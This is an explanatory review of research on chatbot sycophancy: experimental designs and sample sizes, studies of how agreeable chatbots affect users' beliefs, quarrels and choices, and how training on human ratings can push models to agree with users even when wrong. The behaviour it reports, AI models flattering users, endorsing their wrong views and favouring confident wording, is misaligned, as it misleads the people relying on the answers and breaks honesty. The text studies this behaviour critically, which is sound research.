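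| Hidden view | The question and the model | Whether the prompt includes the user's view | The model's shift; its total effect on users | The congruence effect; whether the shift was excessive |
| Answers written for others | The set of answers | Who reads which answer | The effect of tailoring on a given group of readers | Why different readers judge the same text differently |
| Flattery | Stance and facts | The amount of praise | The effect of praise | The effect of a change in stance |
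| No-chat control | The decision to be made | Whether the user chats | The total effect of the chat on beliefs or decisions | Which part of the chat caused it |

### From 65 to 77 per cent

Two of these designs together can explain a change that neither explains alone. Suppose a hidden-view experiment finds that a model supports the user's view 50 per cent of the time when the prompt leaves it out and 80 per cent when the prompt includes it. An experiment with pre-written answers finds that users accept 85 per cent of congruent answers and 45 per cent of incongruent ones. The acceptance rates should then be

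- view hidden: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65
- view shown: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.77.

Showing the model the user's view raises acceptance by 12 percentage points. This equals the model's shift (0.30) multiplied by the users' congruence effect (0.40), because 30 per cent of the answers switch from incongruent to congruent, and users are 40 points more likely to accept each answer that switches.

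Because the 12 points are a product, they cannot sensibly be divided into a share caused by the model and a share caused by the user. Halving either factor would halve the effect. The model's shift would make no difference to acceptance if users accepted both kinds of answer equally often. If the model ignored users' views, acceptance would stay at 65 per cent, even though users would still prefer congruent answers.

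The calculation holds only if answers with the same stance are otherwise alike. Perhaps the model has to stretch the evidence to produce the extra congruent answers, and users accept only 65 per cent of them. Acceptance would then be

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.71,

a rise of 6 points instead of 12. On the other hand, a model that knows the user's view might put everything more pleasantly. If this raised acceptance to 90 per cent for congruent answers and 55 per cent for incongruent ones, the total would be 83 per cent, a rise of 18 points. Researchers can test for such differences by showing readers congruent answers from both versions of the prompt, in random order and without saying which is which.

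Nor does the calculation explain the 0.40, which still mixes motive with prior belief. Prior belief alone could produce a gap that large.

### How many people each comparison needs

Small effects need large samples. For two groups with acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which means the experiment would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. Each person judges one answer.

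Researchers need about 221 people per group to detect the 12-point rise from 65 to 77 per cent. They need about 19 per group to detect the 40-point difference between 45 and 85 per cent, although the approximation is rough for groups this small. Detecting the model's shift from 50 to 80 per cent requires about 36 answers to each version of the prompt and no human participants.

Measuring the two factors separately and multiplying them therefore takes far fewer participants than measuring the 12-point rise in acceptance directly. However, it assumes that answers with the same stance are alike, which the direct test does not. If the model's shift were 15 points instead of 30, the rise in acceptance would be 6 points, and the direct test would need about 945 people per group.

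Swapping answers between users with opposite views can produce a larger effect, which is easier to detect. Suppose the model also supports a doubter's view 80 per cent of the time. A believer who reads an answer written for a doubter then has only a 20 per cent chance of seeing a congruent one, and her probability of accepting the answer is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.53. That is 24 points lower than for an answer written for her, and detecting the difference takes about 59 people per group. Researchers can't report this difference as the effect of sycophancy compared with a neutral answer, because it compares two answers tailored in opposite directions.

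Having each person use both versions of a chatbot can also reduce the number of participants a study needs. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners solving machine-learning problems, aimed for 24 people and had each use a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. The researchers balanced which chatbot came first and which of two tasks each was used for, so that the effects of practice or an easier task wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

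### Threats to these designs

Asking the tenant for her view before she sees an answer may commit her to that view. She may feel foolish if she tells a researcher that she supports rent control and then changes her mind minutes later. If only the group whose view goes to the model has to state it, the researchers can't separate this effect from sycophancy. Suppose stating a view raises acceptance of congruent answers from 85 to 90 per cent and lowers acceptance of incongruent ones from 45 to 40. The shown-view group would then accept 80 per cent of answers, and the researchers would measure a rise of 15 points, although the model's shift accounts for only 12.

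Conlon and Schwardmann asked all participants for their views, which removes most of this difference. But their suggested opening message for the chats repeated the participant's leaning, so people who chatted typically stated it twice and the control group stated it once. Asking everyone may also make the whole sample more committed to their views than ordinary users are. A researcher could ask for people's views some weeks earlier, in a survey about many topics, or ask only a random half and check whether being asked affects the results.

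System prompts cause a different problem, because they rarely change one trait at a time. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how their instructions changed GPT-5.4-mini before they gave it to participants. On one set of questions, the model agreed with users' stated views 54.8 per cent of the time when told to be objective, 71.7 per cent with no special instructions, and 89.5 per cent when told to be very sycophantic. Its accuracy when a user kept challenging its answers was 81.9, 59.6 and 8.7 per cent, respectively. If people react differently to these versions, the cause could be agreement, accuracy or tone.

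Their version without special instructions also matters because a comparison between two extreme prompts can't show which of them caused the difference. In the live experiment of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to a GPT-4o that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. The gap between the groups could arise because approval made people more confident, because condemnation made them less confident, or both. The experiment also doesn't compare sycophancy with honesty, since a model that condemns everyone is no more honest than one that approves of everyone. The researchers did check that commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as their sycophantic version did, so at least that version wasn't unrealistically extreme.

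Fixed answers prevent unwanted changes to what participants read, but participants can't discuss them with the assistant. Jones and colleagues measured how much this can matter in their third experiment. Some participants saw only a single line stating which answer the assistant thought was correct. After reading it, 17 per cent of people gave up their confident and correct answer, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation. The line contained no reasons, so the 25-point difference includes the effects of both reading an argument and discussing it. Showing participants a fixed paragraph with the same argument would separate the two effects.

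A fixed answer also can't change when the user objects, which is when some models are most sycophantic. One compromise is to fix the first answer and let the model reply freely afterwards. The model then can't adapt to the user before the user's first judgement, though later judgements again depend on what each user writes.

Participants may also guess the study's purpose. Those who suspect it is about bias might make a show of accepting unwelcome answers, which would make the congruence effect look too small. Others might give the answers the researcher seems to want. Jones and colleagues' consent form warned participants that the study involved some deception, which may have made them more suspicious of the assistant than they would be at home. Conlon and Schwardmann told people that chatbots might differ in style, but not that the difference being studied was sycophancy. Researchers can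 ask at the end what people thought the study was about, although those who worked it out may not say so.

### The ranked-choice voting experiment

In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preprint from August 2026, participants used an AI system to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups, which differed in whether the information favoured or opposed the system and whether the AI's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic.

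The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes. The sycophantic tone had a smaller but statistically significant effect. Because both were randomly assigned, differences in the groups' prior beliefs are unlikely to explain either result.

But the slant didn't depend on what participants believed. Someone who disliked ranked-choice voting could receive a warm, flattering case in its favour. The experiment therefore tests the persuasive effects of slanted information and a sycophantic tone, but not what happens when a model changes its stance to suit a user. It also can't show how much of the slant's effect was a reasonable response to new information.

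People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the tone. The slant had more effect on people who tended to assume that machines are reliable but, oddly, less on those with more prior trust in AI. Researchers can't assign such traits at random, so these differences may reflect something else, such as education or an interest in politics. A little-known policy also leaves less room for motivated reasoning than a vote on the tenant's own rent would.

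To study sycophancy towards users' opinions, the same experiment could record each participant's attitude at the start and add two groups. Participants in one group would read information chosen to suit their own attitude, while each participant in the other would read the information chosen for a random member of the first. Both groups would read the same mix of favourable and unfavourable material and would differ only in how well it matched the reader's attitude.

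## What people believed, chose and preferred

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on 30 kinds of decision, people with opposite leanings made more similar choices, on average, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, even though its arguments favoured the way each person already leaned. In experiments on quarrels and politics, however, sycophantic chatbots left people more convinced that they were right. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared their sycophantic chatbots with different things.

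### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann took their tasks from an earlier collection, so they couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result. For example, participants had to estimate a tax bill or decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Most of the decisions affected their pay.

In each task, some people leaned towards a high answer and others towards a low one. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the two groups' average final choices, in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat. The gap was 1.03 for people who decided at once. The chats changed it as follows:

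| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning high | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Choices of people leaning low | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Sycophancy cancelled most of that effect, so the gap after the more sycophantic chatbot was about the same as with no chat. The difference between the two chatbots was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), which suggests that sycophancy did influence participants.

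The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although in most individual tasks the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exception was a question about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the gap grew.

Part of the 0.22 may be an artefact of three tasks that offered only two options. Someone who leans towards cooperating and would have done so anyway can't cooperate more after a chat, so any change of mind, even a careless one, brings the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced choices in these three tasks with people's certainty about which option was better, the average narrowing was only 0.13 standard deviations, which is probably the fairer figure.

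The researchers also asked 249 academics, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the results. About 85 per cent correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82 per cent thought that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10 per cent predicted a narrowing of 0.13 or more. Six of the 249 predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would counteract the narrowing.

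### Why a slanted chatbot can narrow the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked reasons for the other, so an opposing argument may affect her more than a supporting one.

Suppose a supporter of rent control knows three arguments for it and an opponent knows three against it. If each argument counts for one point, their opinions stand at +3 and −3. A chatbot then gives each of them the three arguments they already knew and two new ones for the other side. The supporter moves to +1 and the opponent to −1, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2, even though each of them got more arguments for their own side. If the chatbot had given each of them only one opposing argument, the gap would have been 4. It would have grown if the supporting arguments had been the new ones.

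The results fit this account fairly well. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat. The gap narrowed less where a larger share of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. The balance of arguments predicted the change in the gap better than flattery did.

The researchers also consider other explanations. If people had noticed the sycophancy and reacted against it, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the reverse. If the chats had merely made choices more random, accuracy should have fallen, but it did not.

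Extra time to think is harder to rule out as an explanation, because people who chatted spent at least two and a half minutes longer on each decision than people who didn't. The researchers reply that what the chatbot said made a difference, and that the gap did not narrow more in tasks where people took longer. Time is therefore not the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. If three minutes of thought alone would have narrowed the gap by 0.10, then the ordinary chatbot's words narrowed it by only 0.12, and the more sycophantic chatbot's words widened it by 0.07. A control group that spent the same time writing down their reasons could settle this.

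More similar choices aren't always better. There is no correct answer when people decide how much to give a stranger, for example, so they may have learned something or may have moved towards the chatbot's preferences. The researchers take people's greater certainty about their choices as a sign of learning. But certainty is a poor measure of what people learned, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised it more than the ordinary one did while apparently reducing errors less.

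### Conviction after quarrels and political chats

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these disputes.

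Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. In their own experiment, human and AI advisers discussed the same decision with users. The AI affirmed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of conversations and the human advisers in 47 per cent, so the difference between models and people isn't limited to Reddit.

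Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how such affirmation affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the affirming version changed these ratings, in points on a seven-point scale and as percentages of the other group's average.

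| | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither the warmth of the reply nor its label detectably changed these ratings. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, although the researchers didn't assign that opinion at random.

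The affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. The 2025 preprint of this work suggests that this made people less willing to repair the relationship. Similarly, in the economic tasks, the choice of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Its main conclusion is in its title, but Conlon and Schwardmann describe the results more cautiously. They write that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. Rathje and colleagues' paper was still an unreviewed preprint when the news site PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions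 that they are better than average*.

### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of comparison group explains much of the difference between the two studies' findings. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other, while Conlon and Schwardmann also had a control group that didn't chat. If we compare only Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots, people were also more polarised after using the more sycophantic one, by about 0.18 standard deviations. Without the control group, they might have reported that sycophancy polarises choices.

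Cheng and colleagues had no such control, so the critical chatbot may account for some or all of the difference they found. Rathje and colleagues' results would also fit this explanation if standard models had no effect and only explicit instructions shifted attitudes.

The comparison group doesn't explain why the effects differ so much in size. On economic tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot left the average person about 0.09 standard deviations further in the direction she leaned than the ordinary chatbot did. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the live chats about personal conflicts changed people's sense of being in the right by about 0.6 standard deviations and their willingness to repair by about 0.26.

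The strength of the instructions may explain some of this. The affirming and critical chatbots took opposite views of what the user had done, but the instructions for Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots differed by only one sentence. It told the more sycophantic version to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. This raised the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning from 62 to 77 per cent, so almost a quarter still opposed it.

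A more one-sided chatbot might have widened the gap. Across the tasks and both chatbots, polarisation was about 0.011 standard deviations higher for each extra percentage point of supporting arguments. If that trend continued, a chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is a long extrapolation, and none of the 54 other models the researchers tested was as sycophantic as their more sycophantic chatbot.

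Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured choices that affected participants' pay, while Cheng and colleagues asked how people felt and what they intended to do. Feelings may be easier to shift. In the live chats, participants' sense of being in the right changed about twice as much as their intention to make amends, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the economic tasks, the ordinary chatbot clearly narrowed the gap in choices but did not detectably change people's confidence that their original side was right.

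The subject matter could also be important. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their participants never had to judge their own behaviour in a real quarrel. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved.

However, self-image can't be the whole explanation, because the affirming replies had a larger effect on imagined quarrels than on people's own. Whether the reply gives users information they lack may matter more. A chatbot can explain tax rules to someone who has overlooked them. But in a quarrel it has only the user's account, so a reply that supports her adds little that could change her mind. People who imagined the quarrel also had only a short description to go on, which may be why the reply influenced them so much. In Batista and Griffiths's number task, participants depended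 on the AI for new examples, and an ordinary model left them more confident but mostly wrong.

The tenant's question partly resembles both kinds of experiment. The chatbot can draw on studies of rent control that she hasn't read, so an ordinary answer might move her views closer to those of people who disagree with her. But she also has a stake in the vote, and the chatbot might leave out the studies she would dislike.

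### Whether people prefer agreement

In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people rated affirming chatbot replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than critical ones, both for imagined quarrels and their own. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But people might rate a critical reply lower because it is tactless, or because they think it is wrong.

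Naveed and Fain tested a default model, an accuracy-first version and two sycophantic versions. In their first study, 200 people discussed three proposals, such as a four-day working week. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the default model. After statistical adjustment, the accuracy-first version scored 0.64 points lower than the default on satisfaction, 0.52 lower on trust and 0.78 lower on respect for the user's viewpoint.

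The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default model. But with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 points. The default model was also fairly sycophantic, so there may have been little left to gain.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Another model graded the emails from 0 to 5. The first three columns below cover the discussions, and the last covers the emails.

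| | Changed opinion | Opinion became more extreme | Lost confidence | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

Opinions became more extreme less often with the accuracy-first version, but with about 150 discussions per version this could be chance. The higher rate of lost confidence is also uncertain, because the overall test for it narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes. A loss of confidence could be a good result if people had been too sure. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version in the discussions, although there was no detectable difference between the versions in the quality of the final emails.

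As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, some of the dissatisfaction may be due to tone. They told the accuracy-first version to correct users directly, skip unnecessary praise and be respectful. Testing a version that corrected users just as often but more warmly would show how much tone mattered. If it scored as well as the default model, developers could make chatbots more accurate without losing approval.

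Conlon and Schwardmann had far more data, from about 10,000 chats. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though that difference could be chance. The researchers honoured this choice for a random 1 per cent of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly.

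These studies suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to moderately agreeable, then levels off or falls slightly. The evidence for the levelling off or fall is weaker because it comes from policy discussions and economic tasks, and someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may want more agreement than someone estimating a tax bill. According to PsyPost, people in the political experiments enjoyed sycophantic chatbots mainly for the validation.

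Maier and colleagues studied both approval and behaviour. Their participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some decided without discussing it. Participants rated the AI above the human advisers for trustworthiness, rationality and quality of advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

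This doesn't show that people liked the AI because it agreed with them. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation on average, while the human advisers wrote 65. The AI also gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often. People who found their adviser, human or AI, more sycophantic tended to find it less manipulative, but the researchers measured sycophancy and did not vary it.

Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are not statistically significant, but the paper's title goes further than the data allow when it concludes that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. The confidence intervals imply that AI advice could have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1. A fall would make sense if the AI had helped people justify keeping the money.

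Donations seem to have varied about as much with AI advice as without it, so there is little sign that the average also hides polarisation, in which generous people gave more and selfish people gave less. Testing this directly would require the initial preferences of people who received no advice, but the researchers asked only those who were about to receive it.

When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the AI adapted to the people it was advising. The wording of the direct question may also have contributed to the difference, but the result shows that a model's answer in a test can be a poor predictor of its advice to a real user.

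### How ratings can train a model to agree

Developers can train chatbots on people's preferences. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer and gives each answer a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

This can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that people choose the answer that agrees with them in 55 per cent of pairs in which the two answers are equally good. In the standard model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds of preferring one answer to the other. The agreeing answer therefore scores higher by

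ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, full training then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree 88 per cent of the time.

Correctness can outweigh this if raters notice it. If they choose a correct answer over a wrong one 70 per cent of the time, correctness is worth about 0.85 points, and a correct answer that contradicts the user beats a wrong one that agrees with her by 0.65 points. But if raters can barely tell the two apart and choose the correct one only 52 per cent of the time, correctness is worth only 0.08 points. The wrong but agreeable answer wins by 0.12, and a chatbot that used to give the two equally often will give the wrong one 77 per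 cent of the time. So training on ratings is most likely to make a chatbot sycophantic on questions that users can't check.

A reward model may learn to favour answers that match a user's stated view even if the raters are unbiased. The user who gave a claim a probability of 0.8 had good reason to think an answer was 90 per cent likely to be right if it agreed with her and 37 per cent likely if it disagreed. If she rates both answers honestly, she will rate the agreeing one higher. A reward model whose input includes her stated view may then learn that matching it earns a higher score. Motivated reasoning would strengthen this effect, but removing that bias would not be enough to prevent it.

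In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the reward models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes favoured agreeable answers over correct ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked whether this was still true of five publicly available reward models, including the top model in a leading ranking. They selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a user's suggestion to each.

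When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, and the top-ranked model did so in 31 per cent. Each model had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer can't explain this. When the user suggested the correct answer, the models favoured it in 60 to almost 100 per cent of cases.

The reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it carried a warning that the writer wasn't entirely sure. They became less accurate when the correct answer carried such a warning. Training on their scores could therefore encourage the confident wording that makes users less likely to check.

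Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for doubt by removing one pattern from the reward models' internal calculations. The same method didn't work well for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to favour users who were right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* described a similar trade-off in chatbots.

The study doesn't show how much sycophancy a chatbot would learn from these reward models, since the researchers didn't train one. Companies may use better reward models in private, or combine them with other checks. The questions had correct answers, so the results are weak evidence about advice on handling a quarrel or deciding how to vote.

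The timing of ratings could make the problem worse, because a thumbs-up at the end of a chat can reflect the immediate benefits of sycophancy but not its later harms. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and affirmed their worth, but over time it made interacting with other people feel harder and less satisfying.

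If training on approval kept making models more agreeable, newer ones should favour users more. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to the 54 other models, from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency has grown only slightly since 2024, and the growth could be due to chance. This fits the idea that approval levels off, although developers may also have worked to reduce sycophancy. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it could have missed a trend in longer or more personal conversations.

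People's approval can also reflect real improvements. In the same experiment, people rated GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, more than twice the difference that the extra sycophancy made.
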